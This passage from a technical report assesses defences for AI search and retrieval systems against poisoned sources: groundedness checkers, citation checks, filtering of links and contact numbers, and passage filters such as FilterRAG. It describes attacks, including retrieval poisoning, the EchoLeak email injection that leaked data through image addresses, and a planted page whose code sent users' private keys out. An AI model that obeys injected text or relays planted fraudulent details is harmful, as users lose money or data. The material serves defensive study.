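|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| Combination of two entailment models | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge caught fewer hallucinations than the embeddings did, which makes its false-alarm rate look better than it would at an equal catch rate. But Sinha estimated that even at a threshold where embeddings also caught 67% of hallucinations, they would still flag about 78% of the faithful answers. In a test with artificial hallucinations, made by swapping answers between questions, a detector built on similarity and entailment scores had no false alarms. A test that uses only swapped answers can therefore make a nearly useless detector look excellent.

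Entailment models are classifiers trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The two in the table are general-purpose models, while later ones are trained on examples made for checking answers against sources. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to construct realistic factual errors, some of which could be recognised only by combining several sentences. The resulting 770-million-parameter checker, small for a language model, matched GPT-4's accuracy. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses three types of generated claims: ones the context supports, ones it contradicts, and plausible ones that cannot be verified from it. The FaithLens model, with 8 billion parameters, also explains its verdict, which helps a reviewer find the error.

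A general language model can also judge a claim if its prompt contains the passages, the claim and written instructions. It needs no special training, but it costs far more per claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Both judged the same 495 claims, which people had already labelled. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

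| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The two models have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Jev passed many more unsupported claims. For an operator who wants to stop such claims, the third column matters more than the second. Combining the models saved money, but sending Astra randomly chosen claims worked about as well as sending it the ones Jev was unsure about. With only 495 claims, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from choosing the unsure ones.

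### What an accuracy of 80% means for an answer

These claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 sets of documents and claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the task as judging whether evidence documents support a statement. On the full test set of 29,320 claims, Hobbs and Hinson report a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GauntletScore, about the same as the best system on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 sets, the leading systems all score about 60%.

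GauntletScore asks two models questions about each claim, and adds a third unless both are confident that the document supports it. It accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. If an answer contains ten supported claims and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts all ten is 0.819¹⁰, or about 14%. The all-or-nothing rule would therefore withhold most good answers of that length. The real figure should be higher, because benchmark claims are probably harder than those in an everyday answer and errors within one answer tend to occur together. Still, a rule that deletes only the rejected claims looks far more practical.

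In the news summaries, the errors that GauntletScore caught and one of its component models missed were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate text, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time or quantity. GauntletScore's false alarms on claims from Wikipedia mostly came from being too strict, such as rejecting a claim for a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. These patterns are tentative because AI agents read the error samples and no person checked them. A separate rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. That rule wouldn't help the traveller, because 0199 is in the forum comment.

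Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% balanced accuracy for its best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which tended to miss hallucinations. The paper also found that some human labels were wrong and that the benchmark's annotators often disagreed about borderline cases.

GauntletScore is a commercial product, and its makers are fairly open about its limits. The benchmark tests only how well it checks a claim against a supplied text, not how it searches the web or weighs several sources. The product relies on models from other companies, which can change or withdraw them. The test labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

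### How often a citation supports its sentence

A citation lets the reader do the same check by hand. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to. It defines citation thoroughness as the share of all possible accurate citations that the answer includes. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources could have supplied ten accurate citations, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

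*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each citation from the finished report and fetched the cited page. Language-model judges then assessed whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
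|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the sentence citing it is accurate. Onweller and colleagues tested the effect of more searching on two models. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

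The scoring was strict, and a claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, although it may not have been meant to cover them. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best score for citation quality was 65%. Together, these results show only that at least a substantial minority of citations fail in most systems. A larger number of citations doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's research tool averaged 111 effective citations per report, far more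 than the other systems, but its citations were less accurate than Perplexity's.

When a cited source doesn't support a sentence, the model may have relied on another source and failed to cite it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research tools in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. For each sentence, they looked for support in everything the agent had read, then only in the parts with citations, and finally only in the sources that the sentence cites. The stage at which support disappears identifies the type of error. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the sentence relied on.

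Agents that summarised one document at a time made few errors, but 62.0% of sampled sentences in AI-Q's multi-document summaries were wrong. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited information and giving it source extracts instead of other agents' notes raised the share of supported claims by about 5%. The automated method matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between agents are weak evidence.

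A groundedness check gives different results depending on whether the checker reads only the cited page or everything that was retrieved. Checking only the cited page catches misplaced citations, which matter to a reader who follows the link. Checking everything avoids rejecting a claim that another retrieved page supports, but it also makes a planted passage more likely to be counted as support.

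### Faithful to its source and false

The claims in the traveller's case can fall into any of four groups:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage | The number ends in 0142 | The number ends in 0199 |
| Not supported by any passage | You need your booking reference | A number that the model made up |

A groundedness check tests whether an answer matches its sources (the table's rows), but the traveller needs to know whether the answer is true (the columns). The two tests give nearly the same result when every source is reliable, as with the railway specifications. Retrieval poisoning produces answers in the top right-hand cell, which match their sources but are false. A draft that copies 0199 exactly from the forum comment is faithful to its source, and its citation would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests because the link works, the page is about the airline's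 telephone number, and the number is on it.

A better checker doesn't solve this, because "supported" is the right verdict. Under the other half of the rule, which Do Rosario and Atef state explicitly, a claim that is true but absent from the document counts as unsupported. Improving a checker's accuracy means making it apply this definition more consistently.

Poisoned claims may even be easier to verify than honest ones. An attacker writes a short, direct statement for one question, and the model can copy it. An honest answer may combine a long contact page with a magazine article, and the strictness errors described above occur on paraphrases of that kind. The scoring formula in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the advantage visible. For a question q, a claim c and retrieved documents d, it is

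R(c) = max over d of [sim(q, d) · sim(c, d)]₊

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and the system filters out claims that score below a calibrated threshold. Suppose the forum comment has a similarity of 0.9 with the question and 0.95 with the false claim copied from it, which gives the claim a score of 0.855. A true claim paraphrased from a general contact page, with corresponding similarities of 0.6 and 0.8, scores 0.48. Any threshold high enough to remove the false claim would also remove the true one.

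*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) warns that retrieved documents can be stale, incomplete or adversarial, and recommends measuring whether the supplied context supports the agent's claims. This can reveal that the set of documents is incomplete, but it can't identify an adversarial document that fully supports the claim.

Looking for contradictions partly solves this problem. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes returning both the passages that support a claim and those that refute it, and allows the system to abstain. The traveller's checker could then detect that the passages give different numbers, though it might not count this as a contradiction, since an airline can have more than one number. The method also requires that at least one genuine passage was retrieved. In the PoisonedRAG experiments on Natural Questions, nearly all of the five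 retrieved passages were usually planted, so a two-sided checker would usually have found agreement.

The ratio also can't detect omissions, because it counts only claims in the answer. If the hidden instruction in the directory listing makes the model leave out 0142, the sources can still support every remaining claim.

### Searching again for independent evidence

The natural fix is to check each claim against sources that weren't used in the draft. The system runs a new search for each claim, excludes the original passages, and judges whether the results support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) estimates that checking 100 claims costs about $3 with GPT-4o and web search, and $1 with its own system, which uses smaller models. For a million answers with four claims each, that would be about $120,000 and $40,000 respectively. At Do Rosario and Atef's prices,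 comparing the same claims with passages already retrieved would cost about $190 with Jev and $36,000 with GPT-6 Astra. An operator would probably reserve the new search for claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as telephone numbers and medical advice.

The search has to be independent of the claim. A query that contains "0199" will tend to return pages with that number, so the checker will mostly find the fraudster's other posts. Searching for the airline's number without suggesting an answer, and then comparing the results, is better, but that query is close to the traveller's original question, which the fraudster wrote the posts to answer. Going first to the airline's own site avoids this problem, provided the system can identify the site without relying on the same search results.

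The sources have to be independent of one another too, which requires that each publisher learned the fact separately and that the attacker controls none of them. Suppose each page in the new results has a 10% chance of repeating the false number. If two pages are independent, the chance that both repeat it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the second page simply copied its number from the first, the chance becomes

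0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

or 5.5%. If the second page always copies the first, it is 10%, and checking the second page has achieved nothing. An attacker who writes both pages can ensure that they agree.

On the real web, for example, archived copies of the Dark Sourcery posts kept supplying fraudulent numbers. Copies can spread without anyone being dishonest. An online directory may take a number from a forum, and a blogger may take it from the directory. The three pages have different owners and wording, so a checker that counts websites would treat them as three confirmations.

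Comparing the text of pages catches only the crudest copies and would miss reworded ones like the planted texts of PoisonedRAG. Hobbs and Hinson say that GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once. This is the right principle, but their benchmark run hardly tested it because it supplied one document per claim. GauntletScore's component models come from different companies, which makes them less likely to all misread a page in the same way, but three models that correctly read the same false page will still agree.

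There is little evidence on how well a new search works against planted pages. In the closest test, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, giving the answering model more correct knowledge stopped most attacks that used a single PoisonedRAG text but few that used CorruptRAG, which describes the correct answer as outdated. The defence added this knowledge before the model wrote its answer and didn't check claims afterwards, so a separate checker might do better. But a checker that finds both the correct and the planted number would still have to determine which is current, and it could be misled by the planted text's claim that the correct one is outdated. A proper test would plant reworded copies as well as the original page, and would count both the false claims the checker caught and the true claims it rejected.

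Sometimes only one page covers the matter, so the new search returns nothing or the same page again, and the checker has no independent evidence either way. Rejecting every claim that has no second source would remove a lot of correct information. A small clinic's website may be the only source for its opening hours, and the clinic is in a good position to know them. The only pages about Morrowen, a fictional deodorant, came from the person who had invented it, and they made claims about how well it worked. A rule that requires two sources would withhold both the clinic's hours and the deodorant recommendation, unless the system also considered what each publisher could know and what it stood to gain.

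The system could instead name the claim's source in the sentence, for example "a comment on a travel forum gives a number ending in 0199". That sentence is faithful to the source and true. It gives a careful reader a reason to look further, though someone in a hurry may still dial the number.

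## Checking links, contact details and other active content

A telephone number in an answer needs its own check. Software can check a number more easily than a claim about the airline's fees, because the number has a recognisable form and there may be a record of who it belongs to. The same is true of web addresses, images that load from another server, downloads and payment details. All of these can be called "active content" because they do something when the answer appears or when the user clicks, dials or pays.

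A checking program finds each item, converts it to a standard form, compares it with a record, and then keeps, removes or labels it.

### Finding an item and reading it correctly

People write the same telephone number with or without the country code, and with spaces, dots or brackets. The program has to convert all of these to one string of digits before comparing them. A search for ordinary digits would miss the disguised Dark Sourcery numbers that Globes reported, while a broader pattern also picks up dates and booking references.

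The program has to identify the registered domain in a web address. For example, airline.example.com belongs to whoever owns example.com, whatever name comes before it. A link's visible text can differ from its actual address, so the program must read the address.

An international bank account number contains two check digits. To check the number, the program moves its first four characters to the end, converts the letters to digits and divides the result by 97, which should leave a remainder of 1. This catches most typing errors, but a fraudster's real account also passes because the test doesn't show who owns the account. For a download, the program can compute a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash on the publisher's site. This helps only if the site really is the publisher's.

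### Lists of bad addresses and good ones

One common check looks up each address in a list of known malicious sites. Google maintains such a list, called Safe Browsing, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Gemini's defences use it to remove potentially malicious addresses. A lookup is fast, but somebody has to discover the site first. Suppose a fraudulent site stays online for L hours, enters the list after t hours, and receives visits at a steady rate. Then

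share of visits that the list can stop = (L − t) / L

With L = 24 and t = 10, the list can stop at most 58% of visits, and it stops none if the fraudster closes the site after nine hours and opens another.

Malicious sites often disappear quickly. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) started with 24,037 addresses from three databases of malicious sites. It kept those that responded normally and had a valid certificate, and removed links to cloud storage, link shorteners and domain marketplaces. Only 791 addresses were left, though some of the excluded ones were still live.

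An approved list also blocks new malicious sites, because it blocks every site that nobody has approved. This works well for a bank's assistant that only needs to link to the bank's own pages, but poorly for a general search tool, since a good answer may depend on a site that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a link to a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one, and that frequent warnings train people to click through them. A program can follow the redirect and check the final address, though the owner can change the destination later. This check won't catch a fraudulent post on a university's website, because the post is at an approved address.

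Models also write addresses that none of their sources contain. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace suggested to SC Media that systems replace them with addresses taken from a source. A program can easily enforce this by exact comparison, removing any address that doesn't appear in the retrieved passages. The fraudster's address passes this check because it does appear in one of those passages.

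### An answer that sends data out when it appears

An image in an AI answer can leak private text even if the user never clicks it. When a chat window displays an image from another server, the browser usually requests it at once, and the request includes the image's full address. If that address contains private text, the server's owner receives the text.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An attacker would send the employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant (indirect prompt injection). When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions, putting private details into the address of an image in its answer. Displaying the answer would send the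 details out, and the employee would see at most a broken image.

Copilot already had three relevant defences, but each had a gap. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed the ones in this attack because they read like a normal business request. A filter removed links to outside sites but didn't recognise one way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data could leave through it. The last two defences were fixed rules, which work only on the forms of content they cover.

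Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The public notice followed in June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral also mention changes that strip incoming outside content of embedded images and the kind of links the filter had missed. These changes close a channel that attacks could use, so they work even when the classifier doesn't recognise an email as an attack.

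The strictest rule for images is to refuse to load any from outside. Google (2025) lists cleaning formatted text and removing suspicious addresses among Gemini's defences, and The Hacker News reports that the cleaning step keeps outside images from displaying. Microsoft (2025) describes blocking an image channel reported by security researcher Johann Rehberger, then taking similar steps against other channels, such as certain untrusted links. Blocking outside images stops the automatic request but also removes harmless pictures. It doesn't stop a clickable link with private data in its address, so such links need a separate rule.

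OpenAI's rule is less strict. ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler, a program that records public web pages, has already recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, and an address that existed before a conversation and independently of it is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning before opening it.

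The rule applies to the whole address, not just the domain, so a new address with private data added to it won't match, even on a famous site. In this respect, the rule avoids the redirect problem of trusted-site lists. It doesn't guarantee that nothing will leak, however. Microsoft points out that an attacker can learn one bit from whether an assistant uses a tool, and the choice between two public addresses could reveal as much.

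A match also doesn't show that a page is trustworthy, because a crawler can record a fraudulent shop as easily as a legitimate one. OpenAI states that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or that the site won't try to deceive the user. Links to legitimate sites can also fail the check. According to an OpenAI help page, some websites ask the company not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then requests confirmation for every link to those sites.

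A related mechanism, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI says it then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Confirmation gives the user control, but it depends on the user understanding the request. Someone looking for a car in London may reasonably agree to send "London" to a car search service, and may agree just as quickly to a more harmful request.

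### Malicious addresses in seven AI search products

Luo and colleagues tested how often ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi gave users harmful addresses. They started with 100 malicious sites that imitated or advertised products such as popular software, streaming services and cryptocurrency platforms. GPT-4o extracted five keywords from each site's title, headings and description, and turned them into an ordinary question. The researchers then recorded whether each product's answer contained a malicious address, and where.

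Overall, 47% of the answers included a malicious address somewhere, and 34% cited one in the answer itself. An earlier version of the paper breaks the results down by product for the 100 keyword queries:

| Product | Cited without a warning | Cited with a warning | Only in the list of sources | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 9 | 40 | 39 |
| Grok | 41 | 7 | 21 | 31 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 9 | 8 | 57 |
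| TextCortex | 34 | 6 | 11 | 49 |
| Copilot | 14 | 12 | no separate list | 74 |
| Doubao | 10 | 21 | 10 | 59 |
| Kimi | 32 | 4 | 10 | 54 |

These counts give totals of 48% and 34%, close to the final figures. The 34% includes answers that warned about the address or pointed to a legitimate site instead. Without those, the total falls to 24%, so the final paper's 34% probably includes warnings too.

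ChatGPT Search retrieved many malicious addresses but cited few of them, while Perplexity retrieved fewer but cited most of them. A product's safety therefore depends on both the search and what the model does with the results.

Results were worse when the whole query was a malicious address. In the earlier version, Kimi refused or failed to open some addresses, but it cited all the others without a warning. These queries contained no question, so they don't show what happens when a user asks whether a link is safe.

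The 47% comes from queries that were each derived from a malicious site's own text, which makes that site unusually easy to find, so it doesn't measure how often everyday answers contain malicious addresses. The researchers called the queries realistic because 92.8% of the individual keywords had data in Google Trends, but that doesn't show that people search for the five words together. The study also leaves out an important kind of fraud, in which attackers put a page on an otherwise harmless domain. The team removed these cases to keep the keywords relevant, but many of the Dark Sourcery posts reach users this way.

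In the final paper, the AI products were more useful and safer than traditional search engines. Luo and colleagues' conference slides describe the products as safer than traditional search after the team had contacted the companies. The order of events suggests that some companies acted on the reports, though the slides don't show which changes they made.

One of the team's planted pages was harder to deal with. It gave programming instructions for an invented cryptocurrency trading platform, with sample code that would send the user's private key to the platform's server. Perplexity reproduced the code with all eight models the team tried, and told users where to insert their key. According to the team's slides for the August 2025 conference, the page still worked against o3-mini with search. A program could extract the server's address from the code and check it against lists of malicious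 sites, but a newly registered address would not be on them.

### When a model judges the address

Luo and colleagues' own defence works on the finished answer. An agent based on GPT-4.1 reviews the text for six kinds of risk, including phishing, malware and scams, and calls a separate detector to assess each link. It then adds warnings and safer alternatives to the original answer. They tested three detectors:

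- PhishLLM, an existing tool, uses a language model to work out which brand a page represents and whether it asks for login details.
- The XGBoost detector is a small classifier trained on 10,000 addresses. It uses 15 features, such as the domain's age and the length of the address.
- HtmlLLM, the team's own detector, has GPT-4.1 read the address and the page's code.

The test used 46 answers that had cited a malicious address without a warning. Their links led to 83 malicious and 121 harmless addresses that the detectors could open.

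| Detector | Malicious addresses caught (of 83) | Harmless addresses flagged (of 121) | Answers given a warning (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | – | – | 17 |
| PhishLLM | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| XGBoost | 83 | 83 | 46 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 | 13 | 36 |

The XGBoost detector caught every malicious address, but this result is misleading because it also flagged 69% of the harmless ones. One of its features treats any address of 54 characters or more as suspicious, which would count against many harmless pages deep inside a large website. HtmlLLM is much more useful. It caught 81% of the malicious addresses and wrongly flagged 13 harmless ones, which is the 10.7% loss of available information that the paper's abstract calls minor.

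The researchers suggest that PhishLLM did badly partly because about half of the malicious sites weren't phishing sites. But even if both addresses it caught were phishing sites, it missed about 40 others. The agent also did worse with PhishLLM than with no detector. It may have left some addresses alone because PhishLLM wrongly labelled them safe, but 46 answers are too few to be sure.

A success here means the answer gained a warning. The malicious link could still be in the text, so a user who ignored the warning could click it.

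If one link in 1,000 were malicious and HtmlLLM's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the links it flagged would be malicious. The harmless links in this test came from answers, often about software or cryptocurrency, that also cited malicious links, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary links may be lower. It would have to be far lower for an operator to delete every flagged link without annoying users.

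A detector that reads a web page also reads any text an attacker put there, including instructions meant to mislead it. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested this kind of prompt injection against models that look for phishing, and found that even detectors using GPT-5 remained vulnerable. The paper's defence significantly reduced the attacks' success by combining stricter instructions, information from an approved list and a check of the detector's output. With the list and the output check, the defence doesn't depend only on the model's own reading of the page.

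Microsoft calls defences of this sort probabilistic, because they lower the chance of an attack but don't stop every one. It calls a defence deterministic if its design guarantees that a particular attack fails. The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a detector catches 81% of malicious addresses and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65%. A rule that never loads outside images works the same way however many times the attacker tries.

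A rule's gaps are just as consistent, so anyone who finds a form of link that the filter overlooks can use it every time, as the EchoLeak researchers showed. But the developer can close that gap for everybody at once, whereas retraining a classifier may fix some errors and introduce others. A later Google post classes the cleaning of addresses as a deterministic defence, which staff can update quickly through simple configuration changes in a central policy engine. Microsoft's guidance recommends combining both kinds of defence and designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. This seems right, since developers need a fixed rule to guarantee that an image won't load, but they can't write one that detects every new fraudulent shop.

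### Comparing a number with the company's own site

The airline's contact page is the best available record for checking the traveller's telephone number. The program finds the airline's official domain in a register compiled beforehand, then fetches the contact page and compares the numbers. The page lists 0142 but not 0199, so the program can delete 0199 or replace it with a link to the contact page. The persuasive wording of the forum comment doesn't affect the check, because the program never uses it.

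The register has to come from somewhere other than the search that found the forum comment. Luo and colleagues showed why by publishing two websites about an invented subject. The second, published about three weeks after the first, imitated it but changed some of the facts. Its title included "Official Website", and its text called the original untrustworthy. With all eight models, Perplexity identified the imitation as the authentic site and warned users about the original. Six of the eight models drew only on the imitation. Neither site had any outside reputation, which made the original harder to identify than a large airline's site would be, but new companies are in much the same position.

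Even with the right domain, the program should compare the number only with the contact page, because many companies host customer forums under their own domain, where a fraudster could post a number. If somebody breaks into the site and changes the contact page, the program will accept the false number.

Rejecting a correct number is probably a more common error than accepting a false one. A company may have real numbers that its main contact page leaves out, such as those of a local office or a repair contractor. It may also print a number inside a picture or show it only to logged-in customers. An operator who deletes every unmatched number will therefore remove some correct ones. For an airline or a bank, this is a small loss, because the answer can link to the contact page and a false number could cost the caller a lot of money.

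Payment details need a stricter rule because few companies publish their bank account numbers for customers to check against. An operator could reasonably remove all account numbers that come from retrieved passages and send the user to the company's own payment page.

Some telephone numbers have no authoritative record. A small clinic may appear only in directories that copy from one another, and a brand may lose its site when a new owner absorbs it, as happened to Russell & Bromley. The program then can't tell a correct number from a planted one. The operator could still show the number as plain text, with its source but without a button that dials it. Patients of an honest clinic would spend a few extra seconds typing it in.

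## Filtering sources and passages before the model reads them

Deleting the number ending in 0199 from a finished answer leaves the fraudster's other claims in place, such as the claim that the fee was abolished. If the system drops the forum comment before the model reads it, the comment can't affect the draft. To do this, the system can exclude the whole travel forum, or examine the five retrieved passages and discard the ones that look planted.

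### Judging a whole site

| Filter | Evidence it uses | Who maintains it | How quickly it reacts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Past abuse at an address | Security companies, search engines or the operator | After somebody finds the site | The attacker moves to a new address |
| Approved list | A reviewer's decision | The operator | At once, because it excludes every unknown site | Honest sites that nobody has reviewed stay out |
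| Reputation score | The domain's history and its other pages | The search engine | Slowly, as evidence builds up | Strangers' text benefits from the domain's good name |
| Search-spam rules | Forbidden practices such as hidden text | The search engine | Quickly if software spots the practice, later if a person must | Well-written false claims look like ordinary pages |
| Credibility rating | Journalists' assessment of a publisher | A rating organisation | At the next review | Most of the web has no rating |

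Reputation scores are a poor defence against the Dark Sourcery posts on government and university sites. Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This is reasonable for most pages, but it immediately gives a stranger's post on a university site the university's reputation. Conversely, a legitimate clinic that opened last month may score poorly because its domain has no history.

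Requiring every domain to be at least a year old would keep out the clinic as well as a new fraudulent shop. The fraudster could also get round the rule by buying an old, expired domain. Google (2024) began treating this as spam if the buyer's main purpose is to manipulate rankings, and its current examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site.

A filter that blocks pages by address misses copies at other addresses, such as the archived Dark Sourcery posts. Blocking an archive's whole domain would also remove legitimate pages that exist only there. A list of known fraudulent numbers would catch every copy that the program can read, until the fraudster gets a new number.

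Credibility ratings are more useful for checking news than for checking telephone numbers. NewsGuard, which audited chatbots for claims from the Pravda network, also has journalists score news sites out of 100 on criteria such as whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. An operator could exclude sites below a chosen score. This would help against propaganda sites that have already been rated, but a network can open new domains faster than people can review them. A rating also describes a publisher's general habits, so a highly rated newspaper can still be wrong about a particular fact.

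### Google's spam rules and AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam that opens its web search policies. Schwartz quotes both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old one covered techniques that deceive users or "manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one refers to "featuring content prominently" and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the change was meant to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search. PPC Land (2026) points out that it adds no new rules. Google also says it is only a clarification, according to a BBC report relayed by India TV.

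The wording still matters, because a page can supply a sentence to an AI Overview without ranking high for the question the user typed. Germain's hot-dog article clearly fits the new definition. The rule is less clear about a business that adds statistics and quotations to its pages so that AI systems will cite them. Google published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features on the same day, so it evidently doesn't treat all such work as spam.

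Other parts of the policy forbid fake contact information for a business, spam that users add to forums and comment sections, and hidden text. The fraudster's comment and directory listing therefore break several rules, but Google still has to find them. It uses automated systems and, where needed, human review. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Since April 2026, a report from the public can also lead to a manual action, a penalty that follows human review.

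Little is known about enforcement against pages that target AI answers. Google's first spam update after the change ran from 24 to 26 June 2026, worldwide and in all languages, according to *Google’s June Spam Update Is Complete*, a post on the blog of the marketing agency TechWyse. Google called it "a normal spam update", and a second TechWyse post, *Google Launches June 2026 Spam Update*, says it did not target link spam or site reputation abuse. Neither post reports how many sites lost their place in AI answers.

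Earlier anecdotal evidence comes from Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* (2026), which in March collected reports that sites publishing lists to promote themselves had lost ranking, including about 30 found by Lily Ray, a search consultant. But observers pick such examples because the sites have fallen, and a lower ranking in ordinary search results doesn't show that a page has stopped appearing in AI answers.

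India TV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer questions about their anti-spam methods. Anthropic's domain lists and OpenAI's removal of the cloned shops are public, but they don't show how either company chooses among the many sites that nobody has listed or reported.

### What a passage can reveal

A passage filter examines the text itself, so it can catch a planted comment on its first day, on any site. The operator maintains the program and doesn't need a list of addresses. Such filters look for four main signs:

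- **Instructions to an AI system.** A detector may catch the hidden instruction in the directory listing, but the forum comment contains only claims.
- **Odd wording.** Perplexity filters look for this, but on PoisonedRAG's texts they did worse than chance, as Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, point out.
- **Duplication.** This catches identical passages but not reworded ones like PoisonedRAG's.
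- **A planted answer.** A filter can look for signs that somebody wrote the passage to answer one particular question.

### FilterRAG step by step

FilterRAG looks for planted answers. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) observe that a PoisonedRAG text packs words related to both the question and the false answer into a short space. Clean passages usually cover a wider range of content.

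The filter works in four steps:

1. The retriever returns s candidate passages, more than the k passages that the main model will read.
2. A small language model reads the question q and one candidate d, and writes an answer a. This tells the filter which answer the passage supports, so it doesn't need to know the attacker's aim in advance.
3. The filter counts the words in d that match a word in q or a, including repeats, and divides by the number of different words in d. Edemacu and colleagues call the result Freq-Density.
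4. It discards d unless the result is below a threshold ε, which is 0.2 by default. The main model receives the top k of the remaining passages.

In symbols,

Freq-Density(d) = Σ_w freq(w, d) / U(d)

where the sum covers the matching words w, freq(w, d) is how often w occurs in d, and U(d) is the number of different words in d. Two words match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.6, so synonyms can count.

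Suppose the traveller types "airline flight change number" and the forum comment reads "Airline flight change number: call 0199. Flight change number 0199 works all day." The small model outputs "0199". If only exact matches count, the comment has nine matching words, including repeats, and nine different words, so it scores 9/9 = 1 and the filter discards it. A contact page with 150 different words and 15 matches scores 0.1 and stays. A short, genuine entry, "Our flight change number is 0142", has four matches among six different words, so it scores 0.67 and the filter discards it too.

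ML-FilterRAG replaces the single threshold with a trained classifier. The classifier uses Freq-Density, the passage's perplexity, the probability that the small model assigned to its own answer, and the total count of matching words. Edemacu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each question set, using clean texts and extra planted texts that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the originals.

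The table gives their results with GPT-4 as the main model and an attacker who had no access to the retriever.

| | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 90.0% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| Attack success, FilterRAG | 9.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Attack success, ML-FilterRAG | 9.1% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy, no planted texts | 90.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, FilterRAG | 87.0% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
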